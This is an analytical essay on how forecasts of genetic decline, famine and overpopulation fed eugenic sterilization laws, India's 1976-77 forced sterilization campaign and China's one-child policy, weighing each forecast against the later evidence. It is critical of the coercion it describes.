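With so many children tested, chance cannot explain a rise of 2.2 marks, or roughly two IQ points. At Fraser Roberts's rate, the average would have fallen by a little under one point over the 15 years. Eugenic policy cannot explain the rise either, since Britain had no sterilization programme, and confining some of the feebleminded in institutions could have moved the average only slightly. The result therefore refuted the forecast, and the people who expected the decline had themselves chosen the test, helped to pay for it and predicted the direction of the result.

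The result did not rule out a genetic decline. Thomson worried that children had become more familiar with intelligence tests, which would hide a decline. Better schooling or food could have hidden one too. A later Danish study, *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, shows how large such influences might be. Among men born between 1940 and 1980, scores rose in close step with years of education and height, and as families became smaller. Because all of these changed together, the figures cannot show which of them raised the scores, but gains like these could easily hide a genetic loss of under one point in 15 years.

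Bright Scottish children still came from smaller families, which puzzled researchers. *A differential paradox* (Ramsden, 2007) describes how they argued over this until a supposed solution in 1962. That year, Higgins, Reed and Reed reported from records of Minnesota families that people with very low scores were much more likely to have no children. Studies that counted children's siblings had missed these people. Once the Minnesota researchers included childless people, low scorers no longer appeared to have more children than others.

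Later evidence differs by country. *Are we headed towards idiocracy*, a blog post from the Institute for Family Studies, a policy institute, collects genetic studies that imply losses of 0.3 to 0.9 IQ points per generation in Iceland, the United States and Britain, and none in Estonia or Finland. These figures are rough because the genes studied predict success at school better than they predict intelligence. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites population records showing that in Sweden, men with higher cognitive test scores have had more children. Cattell and Fraser Roberts may therefore have been partly right about a genetic trend, but the harm they predicted, a fall in children's performance, did not happen.

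### Why the laws spread anyway

The Scottish results appeared too late to influence the laws of the 1930s, but the arithmetic and the criticism of the family studies were available in time. The historian Diane Paul has used this chronology to challenge the older account that advances in genetics discredited eugenics. By about 1910, geneticists had worked out that many genes could jointly shape one trait. Heron published his criticism of the family studies in 1913, and East and Punnett published their arithmetic in 1917. Most national sterilization laws came between 1933 and 1940, and governments with older laws began to enforce them more strictly.

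Paul's explanation is partly financial. In the 1910s and 1920s most American eugenicists preferred to keep the feebleminded in institutions, and many people opposed sterilization as ineffective, unfair or an encouragement to promiscuity. Then the Depression strained public budgets. A state could discharge a sterilized inmate and stop paying for a bed, and prominent opponents of the operation came to think it sensible. Paul also finds considerable evidence that supporters of the laws cared little whether feeblemindedness came from heredity or upbringing. They thought the feebleminded made bad parents either way, so a calculation about gene frequencies was irrelevant to them.

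Eugenicists who did care about heredity readily gave up the claim that one generation would be enough, but they kept the policy. Herbert Jennings, an American zoologist who did much to explain the slowness of selection to the public, wrote in 1930 that "every case saved is a gain". This leaves out the harm to the people sterilized. Fisher's assumptions imply nearly six sterilizations for each case prevented in the next generation, and for a trait that affects 1 person in 1,000 the figure is about 17. Both figures also assume that every diagnosis was correct, but Carrie Buck's was wrong.

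Scientists who knew that eugenic claims were wrong did not always say so publicly. In June 1934, with Germany's sterilization law already in force, a member of Britain's Genetical Society proposed letting its committee comment freely in the press on questions of heredity, because he wanted the society to answer Nazi claims about Jewish blood. Aylward and colleagues report that members rejected the motion by ten votes to five. The president, J. B. S. Haldane, publicly opposed Nazism but feared that a protest would split the society.

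The historians Nils Roll-Hansen and Daniel Kevles give science more credit. Roll-Hansen argues that growing knowledge of human heredity showed that selection was inefficient, and that this knowledge was largely responsible for the decline of eugenic thinking in the 1940s and 1950s. Scientific findings can take decades to affect practice, so the fact that a finding came early does not show that it had no effect. Kevles emphasizes a group of geneticists, including Haldane and Jennings, who turned against the cruder forms of eugenics partly because of progress in their field. The fate of the Eugenics Record Office supports both historians. Outside scientists inspected it twice in the 1930s and judged its enormous files practically useless, and its funding stopped at the end of 1939.

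Paul concedes that she studied mainly famous geneticists, who may not have been typical of the doctors, social workers and politicians who ran the programmes, and she accepts Roll-Hansen's point about delay. But she replies that a theory of delayed influence needs a time limit, because without one any later decline would seem to confirm it. The two sides also define eugenics differently. One means the class and race prejudices of Davenport's generation, which many geneticists had rejected by the 1930s. The other means the belief that society should influence who has children, which many of the same geneticists still held, and which scientists as eminent as Francis Crick and Linus Pauling defended again in the 1950s and 1960s.

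The timing supports Paul's account of the laws. She attributes the end of the programmes to the movement for patients' and women's rights in the 1960s and 1970s, which made childbearing a private matter. The Hardy-Weinberg rule then came to seem obvious proof that eugenics was futile, although the mathematics had not changed since 1908.

A surgeon sterilized Carrie Buck in 1927, ten years after East and Punnett published. Japan passed its broader sterilization law in 1948, the year after the second Scottish survey. The United States, Germany, Sweden and Japan together sterilized more than half a million people under their eugenic programmes, all but a few thousand of them after 1917.

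## The population bomb and forced sterilization in India

*Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) puts the number of people India sterilized in 1976–77 at 8.3 million. That is about fifteen times as many as the United States, Germany, Sweden and Japan sterilized under all their eugenic programmes combined. The fear this time was of too many people, whatever traits they inherited. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, the best-known forecaster of a population disaster, wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that it was pointless to worry about genetic effects four or five generations away when the urgent task was to have fewer people now.

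### Famine in the 1970s, whatever anyone did

David Brower, head of the American conservation group the Sierra Club, asked Ehrlich to write a book quickly, hoping to influence the 1968 presidential election. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Ehrlich and his wife Anne drafted it from lecture notes in about three weeks. The publisher wanted only one author's name on the cover.

*The Population Bomb* opens with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial increase in the world's death rate. He wrote that growing more food might save many lives, but would only be a "stay of execution" unless governments also controlled population. He thought the outcome would probably be clear within nine years.

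Most warnings of this kind forecast what will happen if nobody acts. Ehrlich predicted famines in the 1970s regardless of what anyone did, and only his forecasts for later years depended on action. He also conceded that even drastic population control takes decades to work. By his own reasoning, then, compulsory sterilization could not prevent the famines he predicted for the 1970s, only later ones, for which he gave neither dates nor numbers.

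In the prologue to the 1971 revised edition of *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich changed the date of his forecast, writing that hundreds of millions of people would die "in the 1970s and 1980s". The first edition had estimated that at least 3.5 million people would starve in 1968, and the revised edition gave a minimum of ten million for each year of the 1970s.

Ehrlich took part of his plan for the famine years from *Famine—1975!*, a 1967 book by the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a former diplomat. Defant (2026), in *A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism*, quotes their prediction that "the calamity will be upon us by 1975". The Paddocks wanted the United States to ration food aid by triage, as army doctors do when there are too many casualties to treat. Countries that could manage alone, such as Libya, which could buy food with oil money, would get nothing. Grain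 would go to countries that could feed themselves after some help, such as Pakistan, or at least its western half. Countries beyond hope would also get nothing, and the Paddocks thought India was probably among them. Ehrlich saw "no rational choice" except to adopt some form of this scheme.

Ehrlich also supported compulsory sterilization in India. Sripati Chandrasekhar, the Indian minister in charge of family planning, had suggested sterilizing every man with three or more children. Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed the Indian government to go ahead, and should have offered helicopters, vehicles, surgical instruments and doctors to train paramedics. He called this "coercion in a good cause". This is hard to reconcile with his proposal to deny India food aid, since a government cannot use food to pressure a country it has already decided not to feed. Ehrlich partly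 addressed this by treating India as several areas, some of which might receive aid while others did not.

In the last chapter of *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich reasoned that if he was right, the effort would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would still end up better fed and better housed. This is a fair argument for better seed and more clinics, which do some good whether or not a famine is coming. It does not extend to forced sterilization, which brings the victim no benefit if the famine never comes, or to classing a country as "hopeless" and letting its people starve.

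### Population, food and deaths

Ehrlich was roughly right about the number of people. He put the doubling time of the world's population, then about 3.5 billion, at 37 years, and the doubling took about 43. In the 1960s, United Nations demographers projected between 6.1 and 6.5 billion people for 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But the growth rate had already peaked. The geographer Daniel Luten, quoted in an encyclopedia article on *The Population Bomb*, dated the peak to 1963, five years before the book came out.

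The figures below cover the decade for which the famines were forecast. They come from the United Nations, its Food and Agriculture Organization and the Indian government.

| | About 1970 | About 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.7 billion | 4.4 billion |
| World cereal harvest | 1.19 billion tonnes | 1.55 billion tonnes |
| Deaths per 1,000 people, world | 12 | 10 |
| Births per woman, world | 4.8 | 3.7 |
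| Population of India | 548 million | 683 million |
| India's grain harvest | 108 million tonnes | 130 million tonnes |
| Births per woman, India | 5.2 | 4.5 |

World cereal output grew by 30% over the decade and population by 20%, so there was about 8% more grain per person by the end. The death rate fell, and the share of people in developing countries without enough to eat later dropped from 33% to about 16%.

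Famines did kill people in the 1970s. The economist Stephen Devereux's 2000 list of twentieth-century famines attributes up to 1.5 million deaths to Bangladesh in 1974, between 1.5 and 2 million to Cambodia at the end of the decade, a few hundred thousand to Ethiopia, and about 100,000 each to the Sahel and the Indian state of Maharashtra. The total is around four million, or 2% of 200 million, the lowest number that "hundreds of millions" could mean. Population growth also explains little about the worst of these famines. Cambodians starved under the Khmer Rouge, and Amartya Sen showed that Bangladesh had more food per head in 1974 than in the years on either side. Floods had put Bangladeshi farm labourers out of work, and they could not afford rice.

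In *The Population Explosion* (1990), the Ehrlichs defended the forecast by writing that at least 200 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. This wider count includes children weakened by poor diets who then died of measles or diarrhoea. There were many such deaths, but they had been at least as common before 1968. The count does not support the forecast of a substantial rise in the death rate, because the rate fell.

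Between 1971 and 1981, India's population grew by a quarter and its grain harvest by a fifth, so the country grew slightly less grain per person at the end of the decade than at the start. The big improvement had come just before. Drought had cut the harvest to 72 million tonnes in 1965–66, and India imported about 10 million tonnes of grain in 1966. Two years later farmers harvested a record 95 million tonnes, thanks to good rain and new short-stemmed wheat that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* reports that farmers eventually grew three times as much wheat and twice as much rice on the same land. By 1981 India imported less than a million tonnes of grain and no longer depended on American shipments, though ordinary Indians still ate about as poorly as before.

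Pakistan, which the Paddocks considered promising, did no better than India. Ehrlich had put his hopes in "the tough-minded leadership of President Ayub Khan", who fell from power within a year of the book's publication. East Pakistan, which Ehrlich would have been willing to leave out, did suffer a famine after it became Bangladesh. But the country was not hopeless either. It later roughly tripled its rice harvest and cut births to about two per woman.

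### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that people would find or invent substitutes for whatever ran short, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the bet covered $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same amounts cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

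World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* records that Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which means the basket had lost 58% of its value. According to Leo Magazine's *The Bomb That Never Went Off*, Ehrlich immediately argued that the bet had measured the wrong thing.

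Simon was lucky with the timing of the bet. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of commodity booms, a deep recession followed, and in 1985 the international cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists later replayed the wager for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won about six in ten. This weakens the bet as evidence for Simon's optimism, but it does not support the famine forecast, because metal prices have very little to do with whether people in Bihar can eat. Ehrlich had helped choose the metals, but he was right that the bet measured the wrong thing.

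### The defence that the warnings worked

Ehrlich forecast mass starvation in the 1970s in spite of any crash programme. For that decade, this rules out the defence his admirers sometimes offer, that the famine did not come because people heeded the warning. If the warning had prevented the famine, the forecast would have been self-defeating, and we would judge him differently. The defence might still apply to the broader alarm about population and food, of which his book was the loudest expression.

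The defence is partly valid for that broader alarm. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation began the research in Mexico that led to the new wheat varieties, and it later extended the work to Asia partly because of concern about feeding growing populations. India bought 18,000 tonnes of the Mexican seed in 1966. The worry about hunger was useful, but the people who acted on it had finished the decisive work before *The Population Bomb* appeared in May 1968, at about the time Indian farmers were harvesting the record wheat crop.

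Food aid also helped, although the Paddocks recommended withholding it. During the drought of 1965–67, the United States sent India about a fifth of the US wheat crop. If President Johnson had treated India as beyond saving, a great many Indians might have starved, and the forecast would have looked correct.

Sterilization could hardly have prevented a famine in the 1970s. The campaign began only in April 1976, and preventing a birth in 1977 would have reduced the demand for food in 1978 only by what one small child eats. The forecast of mass starvation therefore failed because it was wrong, not because sterilization averted the famine.

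### Foreign pressure and Indian choices

In 1952, long before foreigners demanded a population policy, India started the world's first national family planning programme, which offered advice and contraceptives on a small scale. In 1958 the economists Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover, working at Princeton, gave governments an economic reason to do more. They calculated that if India's birth rate fell by half over a generation, income per person after thirty years would be about 40% higher than if the rate did not change. The Ford Foundation began paying for family planning work in India the next year, and the Population Council, founded by John D. Rockefeller III, sent advisers.

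Then the monsoon failed twice. Johnson stopped signing long-term agreements on food and released grain to India a month or so at a time, a practice officials called the "short tether". He mainly wanted India to spend more on farming, but he was also annoyed by its criticism of the war in Vietnam and concerned about its population growth. The historian Matthew Connelly, in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), documents Johnson's unwillingness to spend aid on countries that neglected their population growth. The Food for Peace Act of 1966 required the president to take into account countries' efforts to address it. That year, India set up a separate department of family planning, with numerical targets for its field staff.

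Foreign pressure in the 1960s is well documented, but there is much less evidence that it influenced the decisions of 1976. Washington had suspended most of its economic aid to India in December 1971, during the war over Bangladesh, and had little left to withhold. At a United Nations conference in Bucharest in 1974, India's minister, Karan Singh, opposed the Western emphasis on birth control and said that development was the best contraceptive.

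Indian politics changed in June 1975, when a court convicted the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, of malpractice in her 1971 election campaign. Instead of resigning, she declared a national Emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. In April 1976 Karan Singh announced a National Population Policy that reversed the reasoning of his speech in Bucharest. He now argued that India could not wait for education and economic growth to bring down the birth rate, because population growth was itself holding them back. This is an argument from delay loss, but he gave no estimate of how much harm a year or two of waiting would do. The same month, the Supreme Court ruled that people detained under the Emergency could not ask judges to release them.

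Gandhi's younger son Sanjay held no government post, but he made sterilization a leading part of his personal five-point programme and toured the districts to press for results. Sur's *Why is the Vaccination Rate Low in India?* cites a 1979 finding by Davidson Gwatkin that a state's distance from Delhi could account for two-thirds of the differences between states in how far they exceeded their earlier sterilization totals. Distance had made no difference before 1976. The World Bank and the Ford Foundation had no reason to care more about Haryana, which borders Delhi, than about distant Kerala, so the pattern suggests that the pressure came from Sanjay Gandhi and the politicians around him.

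Foreign donors nevertheless kept funding the sterilization programme. Singh and Vincent cite $66 million from the World Bank between 1972 and 1980, though compulsion lasted less than a year of that period. Connelly records that the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, visited in November 1976 and praised the government's political will, the same month that police rounded up the men of Uttawar. Connelly also disputes the idea that foreigners imposed population control on India, because Indians helped found the international movement. The International Planned Parenthood Federation was created at a conference in Bombay in 1952.

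Outsiders spread the forecast, paid for part of the programme and welcomed the rising number of sterilizations, but Indian leaders decided to use force. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, writes that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies in some countries. That is plausible as a claim about general opinion, but in India the programme, its targets, the "short tether" on food aid and Chandrasekhar's proposal all came before Ehrlich's book, and there is little evidence that anyone in Delhi acted because of it.

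### The quotas of 1976–77

The central government set a target of about 4.3 million sterilizations for 1976–77, up from the 2.7 million performed the year before. States competed to exceed the target and performed almost twice as many. By Singh and Vincent's count, 6.2 million of the operations were vasectomies, up from 1.5 million in 1975–76. Surgeons preferred to sterilize men because a vasectomy patient could go home the same day, whereas sterilizing a woman then required major abdominal surgery. Men also held nearly all the government jobs, so officials could pressure them by threatening those jobs.

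The policy did not make sterilization compulsory nationwide, but it allowed states to pass their own compulsory sterilization laws. Maharashtra's legislature approved one for parents of three children, though it never came into force. Officials elsewhere pressured people without such a law. They withheld pay and promotions from schoolteachers and other state employees until they were sterilized or recruited enough other people for the operation. They demanded sterilization certificates from families who wanted housing, irrigation water, ration cards or treatment at a public clinic. District officers who met their quotas won gold medals. In news footage from October 1976, preserved by Retro Report, Indira Gandhi said her government wanted "to create an atmosphere" in which people understood the programme's importance.

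Health workers also lied about whether the operation was final. *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur, 2021) quotes a survey conducted in four states at the time, which found that staff told people sterilization would stop childbirth permanently, then quietly assured the more hesitant that a doctor could reverse it if they wanted another child. But according to Singh and Vincent, doctors in India were not performing reversals.

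A commission of inquiry under Justice J. C. Shah, set up by the next government, found that 548 unmarried men had been sterilized. It also recorded 1,778 complaints of deaths linked to the operations. Nobody established the cause of each death, but the commission is unlikely to have heard from every bereaved family.

Gandhi called an election for March 1977, apparently expecting to win. Her party lost every one of the 85 seats in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, and she lost her own. The new government dropped compulsion, and the annual number of sterilizations fell below one million. Once Indians could vote again, the policy was easier to reverse than the men's operations.

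After the defeat, no party wanted to be associated with vasectomy again, so family planning workers turned to women. In the national survey of 2019–21, 38% of married women of childbearing age had been sterilized, while 0.3% relied on a husband's vasectomy, although vasectomy is simpler and safer than female sterilization.

### Births, murders and vaccinations

Any effect on births is surprisingly hard to find. Singh and Vincent counted the children living in 54,044 households in a 1986–87 government survey, and compared districts where sterilizations had risen sharply during the Emergency with districts where they had risen less. They found no overall fall in births after 1976 where coercion had been heavier. In those districts, couples who already had two or more children in 1976 went on to have slightly more, perhaps because they distrusted family planning staff or wanted to have a son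 before coercion resumed. This increase did not hold in every version of the analysis.

This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The survey recorded only children still living at home, so it missed those who had died or moved out. When Singh and Vincent classified districts by the share of couples sterilized instead of by how fast that share had jumped, the estimated effect changed sign, and couples who already had children went on to have fewer additional children. A modest effect would also be hard to detect. If each of the 8.3 million operations prevented 1.5 births over the following ten years, India would have had about 1.2 million fewer births a year out of some 22 million, a fall of 5–6%.

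The sterilization campaign may have reduced births a little, but births per woman were already falling and kept falling after compulsion ended, from 5.2 in 1971 to about 2.0 today. The claim that nothing milder than compulsion would work was false even within India. In Kerala, where most women could read and most villages had a clinic within reach, births per woman fell from 4.1 to 2.8 between 1971 and 1981.

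The study is mainly about violence. Singh and Vincent collected police figures for 199 of India's roughly 360 districts from 1972 to 2013. They called a district "high-coercion" if its sterilization figure had risen by more than the median, to at least 4.4 times the previous year's level. They asked whether crime changed more after 1976 in the high-coercion districts than in the others. This comparison removes any fixed difference between districts, such as one always having been more violent. It gives the right answer only if crime in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the campaign.

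The annual murder rate rose by about 8 per million people more in the high-coercion districts than elsewhere, and the rate of reported rapes by about 7 per million more. These differences equal 17% and 33% of the average rates over the whole period. The gap in murders lasted until about 2006. Property crime did not rise in the same way.

The murder finding is the more convincing of the two. Police record most killings, and the estimate stays between 12% and 17% under different measures of coercion. It also holds when Singh and Vincent weight districts by population. Reported rapes depend on whether women go to the police and whether the police record the complaint, and Indian law does not count rape within marriage. The rise in reported rapes appears mainly in states with more police per person, which suggests that some of it reflects better recording. It also becomes smaller and less certain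 with population weighting.

Even the murder result is uncertain. Only four years of figures precede the campaign, which is a short period for judging whether the two groups of districts were following parallel trends, and the high-coercion districts already had lower literacy. The explanation is also incomplete, because the average vasectomy patient was about 35 in 1976 and most people arrested for murder and rape in later decades were younger than these men. Singh and Vincent suggest that humiliated fathers passed on harsher ideas about manhood to their sons. They find lower life satisfaction among men in high-coercion districts, and more acceptance of wife-beating, which is consistent with the idea but does not prove it.

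Researchers have also studied how the campaign affected trust in doctors. The ministry that ran the sterilizations launched India's immunization programme about a year later, often with the same local staff. In recent vaccination drives, some parents have feared that the vaccines cause sterility. Sur compared states by how far their sterilizations in 1976–77 exceeded the previous year's. He estimates that average exposure to the campaign reduced completion of recommended childhood vaccinations by 8.1 percentage points. The national average was 32.1% across all thirteen vaccines in the survey, and coverage of the basic ones was 62%. The effect was largest for vaccines given at birth, and mothers in the most exposed states were more likely to give birth at home, often because they or their families did not trust the hospital.

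In his second paper, Sur estimates that average exposure reduced the use of public health facilities by 18.6 percentage points, from a base of 44.2%. Many people paid private practitioners with no medical qualifications when a trained doctor nearby would have seen them for free.

These are very large effects for a campaign that had ended almost forty years earlier, and I would not be surprised

 if a finer comparison shrank them. Sur relies on a state's distance from Delhi to separate the campaign's influence from everything else. He checks that distance was unrelated to earlier sterilizations, population growth and votes for Gandhi's party. But there are only a few dozen states and territories, and those near Delhi have more in common than Sanjay Gandhi's visits. Pelras and Renk (2023) worked with districts instead, using sterilization records they had compiled jointly with Singh and Vincent.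 They too found lasting damage to the use of health care, immunization and child health, which makes it less likely that Sur's result is only a difference between north and south.

### The quarrel over Ehrlich's record

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, 2026) describes him as a prolific researcher who also led the effort to create a biological preserve near Stanford's campus. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) calls him a scientific crusader who believed scientists had a duty to speak out.

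The argument resumed on 18 November, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to Paul Ehrlich. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that it called him a "visionary", gave only one paragraph to the book that made him famous, and put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She thought his support for compulsory sterilization in India deserved at least as much space as his work on butterflies. Bolt (2026), in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, had made a similar complaint two days earlier from the political right. Rotter (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*, wrote that Ehrlich need only have said, at some point in the past 25 years, that he was wrong and glad of it.

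In a 2009 essay, the Ehrlichs admitted that the book's imagined scenarios of the future had been "way off", especially in their timing. But the book had presented those scenarios only as possibilities, whereas its prologue made a forecast without qualification. In the same essay, they maintained that the book had been too optimistic. Defant notes that in 2015 Ehrlich said he would use even more apocalyptic language if he were writing it again.

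Ehrlich's defenders point to population growth. In MAHB's *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich*, an obituary from Sustainable Population Australia notes that the world has added 5 billion people since 1968 and concludes that the general thrust of his work was correct. But the share of people who go hungry has fallen despite that growth, which counts against his forecast on food. His defenders have a stronger case on the loss of wildlife and the strain on the climate, which he also wrote about. Noahpinion, in *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*, accepts that the famine forecast failed completely but still argues that people should listen to warnings of environmental catastrophe. That is reasonable, but Ehrlich went beyond warning people and asked governments to sterilize them on the strength of his forecast.

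## China's one-child policy

From 1980 to 2015, China's government limited most parents to one child. Indian voters had ended compulsory sterilization within a year, but Chinese parents could not vote out the one-child policy. The government's forecast was also more precise than Ehrlich's. A small team under Song Jian, an engineer who worked on missile control, calculated that China could have 4.26 billion people by 2080, more than four times its 1980 population.

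### A century of fixed fertility

Song had trained in Moscow in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine such as a rocket on course. UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. In 1975 Song visited a Dutch university and met Geert Jan Olsder, a mathematician who was applying similar methods to birth rates. According to an article on Wenxuecity (2024), warnings about the world's limited resources had inspired Olsder's work. The best known of these warnings was *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, a group of businessmen and scientists.

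Song's calculation started with the number of Chinese people of each age and sex. For each year ahead, the computer made everyone a year older, removed those expected to die and added newborns. Births depended on the number of women of childbearing age and on the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime if current birth rates never changed. The team picked several values for this rate and held each fixed for a century.

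| Children per woman, held fixed | Approximate population in 2080 |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.3 billion |
| 2.3 | 2.1 billion |
| 2.0 | 1.5 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.8 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.4 billion |

The forecast's arithmetic was correct. If women have three children each, every generation is roughly 40% larger than the one before, and China's population was so young that it would have grown for decades even if women had only two. But the forecast also assumed that fertility would stay the same for a hundred years, which was a weak assumption because fertility had halved in the previous eight years.

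The headline figure was also out of date. *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) traces the fertility rate of 3.0 to a survey for 1975, and by 1978 the actual rate was about 2.7. Better data later showed that the 1975 rate had been about 3.6. Song and a co-author responded in 1985 that "such a difference in fertility has no effect for population projection". But in their own table, a difference of 0.3 children, between 2.0 and 2.3, changes the projected population by about 600 million.

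The team also claimed that the best population for China in about 2080 would be 700 million or less. This target did more to justify a one-child limit than the forecast of 4.3 billion did, because two children per couple would have been enough to avoid 4.3 billion, while reaching 700 million required a rate closer to one than to two. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, call these claims pseudo-scientific. Calculating an optimum for 2080 required knowing how much food Chinese farmers would be able to grow by then and how people would want to live, and nobody knew either.

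### Did the model decide the policy?

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has made the fullest case that Song's projections shaped the one-child policy. Greenhalgh (2005), in *Missile Science, Population Science*, argues that Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club of Rome's work and persuaded China's leaders that limiting nearly everyone to one child was the only solution. Her 2008 book, *Just One Child*, develops the argument and describes a handful of aerospace engineers taking over population policy. After the Cultural Revolution, China's leaders were eager to base decisions on science, and few social scientists could compete with Song, who had computers, the trust of the military establishment and a talent for presentation. Marketplace (2010), citing Greenhalgh's book, reports that his projections "wowed" the audience at key meetings.

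Whyte and colleagues give the politicians a larger role. They report that the leadership was already considering a one-child limit in 1978, because Deng Xiaoping and others wanted income per person to rise as fast as possible. They also say Chen Muhua, the official newly in charge of birth control, played a critical part in pushing for it. Song began sending his reports to officials only in late 1979. Olsder thinks China would have adopted some population policy anyway, perhaps a little later.

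The two accounts are compatible. The dates make it unlikely that Song gave the leaders the idea, but they could have acted on it in several ways, such as encouraging one child and tolerating two. Greenhalgh credits Song's work with breaking a political deadlock, and that work helps explain why the government chose the strictest version and applied it to almost everyone. Whyte and colleagues caution that the record of the decision is still unclear.

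### Later, longer, fewer

Much of what the policy was supposed to achieve happened before it began. Gu and Cai (2011) put fertility at 5.81 children per woman in 1970 and 2.72 in 1978. The decline was one of the fastest in history and took place mostly among poor farmers.

The government drove the fall in fertility with a campaign called "later, longer, fewer". Women were to wait until 25 to marry in the city and 23 in the country. Couples were to leave at least four years between births and stop at two children in the city or three in the country. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, cites an estimate that the delay in marriage caused at least a third of the fall in fertility during the decade.

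Whyte and colleagues show that this campaign was coercive, although some demographers remember it as largely voluntary. Local birth planning workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles to catch unauthorized pregnancies early. They harassed women who became pregnant without permission, along with their families, until the women agreed to an abortion. They also threatened to deny extra babies household registration, which would leave them without ration coupons or schooling. Between 1971 and 1973, insertions of intrauterine devices, a long-lasting contraceptive, rose from 6.2 million to 14 million a year, and female sterilizations rose from 1.7 million to almost 3 million.

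In 1980 China chose between two compulsory programmes, the one-child policy and an existing one that had brought fertility close to the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman.

### Enforcing the limit

Birth planning workers enforced the new limit most harshly in 1983, when doctors performed 20.7 million sterilizations, 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million IUD insertions. China performed about two and a half times as many sterilizations that year as India did in 1976–77.

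Even so, fertility dropped in 1980, rose again and then fluctuated instead of falling steadily through the decade. The government was partly responsible, because in 1980 it relaxed the late-marriage rules that had worked well, apparently thinking they no longer mattered if each couple had only one child. Young people rushed to marry, and a wave of first births followed. The breakup of the collective farms also made it harder to monitor villagers and gave them more reason to want sons.

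In the mid-1980s, rural resistance forced the government to let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, which made the national average limit about 1.5 children. In 1991 the central government made local officials personally responsible for meeting birth targets. Officials who missed them could lose a promotion or their post, even if the local economy was doing well. Fines for an extra child rose to two or three years' average salary in many provinces, and parents often paid them off over 7 or 14 years. Some parents gave up or abandoned babies, mostly daughters, and foreigners adopted about 120,000 children from Chinese orphanages.

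Peng Peiyun, who oversaw enforcement in those years, died in December 2025 at 96. Yi (2026), in *The end of China's one-child policy, 10 years later*, objects to obituaries that called her reform-minded and notes that nobody ever held her accountable.

### The plan that one county tried

A Communist Party school in Shanxi province hired Liang Zhongtang in 1978. He hoped to teach Marxism, but his superiors soon assigned him to lecture local officials on family planning. At a demography conference in Chengdu in 1979, he proposed letting couples have two children if they married late and waited several years between births. Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades* reports that nobody there spoke for or against the idea.

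Spacing births further apart slows population growth even if women have just as many children. If women give birth at 24 and 30 instead of 22 and 24, their average age at childbirth is 27 instead of 23, and a century contains 3.7 generations instead of 4.3. In 1985 John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated that Liang's plan could keep China below the official target of 1.2 billion people in 2000. China had about 1.25 billion people by then under the one-child policy.

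The government had a reason to hurry, because the large generation born after the famine of 1959–61 was about to reach childbearing age. But trying Liang's plan nationwide for five years first would have added few people compared with the growth Song forecast. China had roughly 20 million births a year. If a one-child rule could have halved that immediately, which the real one came nowhere near doing, the five-year delay would have added at most 50 million people. Song forecast more than three billion extra people, so the delay would have added around 2% of that, even allowing for some descendants.

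In 1985 Liang persuaded the authorities to try his plan in Yicheng, a mostly rural county in Shanxi. *Too early or too late* (Qin and Wang, 2017) describes the rules. Rural couples could have a second child if they married three years after the legal minimum age and the wife had her first baby at 24 and her second at 30. She also needed a permit, and the couple had to accept sterilization afterwards. Urban couples were still limited to one child. Enforcement was loose at first, and more than half of the second children born in the first decade had no permit.

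Local officials had feared a population explosion, but Yicheng's population grew by 20.7% between 1982 and 2000, compared with 28.4% in Shanxi and 25.5% in China as a whole. The county's birth rate had been below the provincial average since the 1940s, so its slower growth is weak evidence about the effect of the two-child rule, though Liang's supporters took it as proof that the rule worked just as well as a one-child rule.

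Qin and Wang therefore built an artificial comparison county from five other Shanxi districts and counties, weighted so that their combined birth rate closely followed Yicheng's from 1972 to 1984. They found no clear difference in birth rates between 1985 and 1990, but in 2000 and 2010 Yicheng had about two more births per 1,000 people each year than the comparison county. China had about 12 births per 1,000 people in 2010, so this is a real difference but far from a surge in births. The estimate may be too high, because two city districts make up more than half of the comparison county and city people generally have fewer children.

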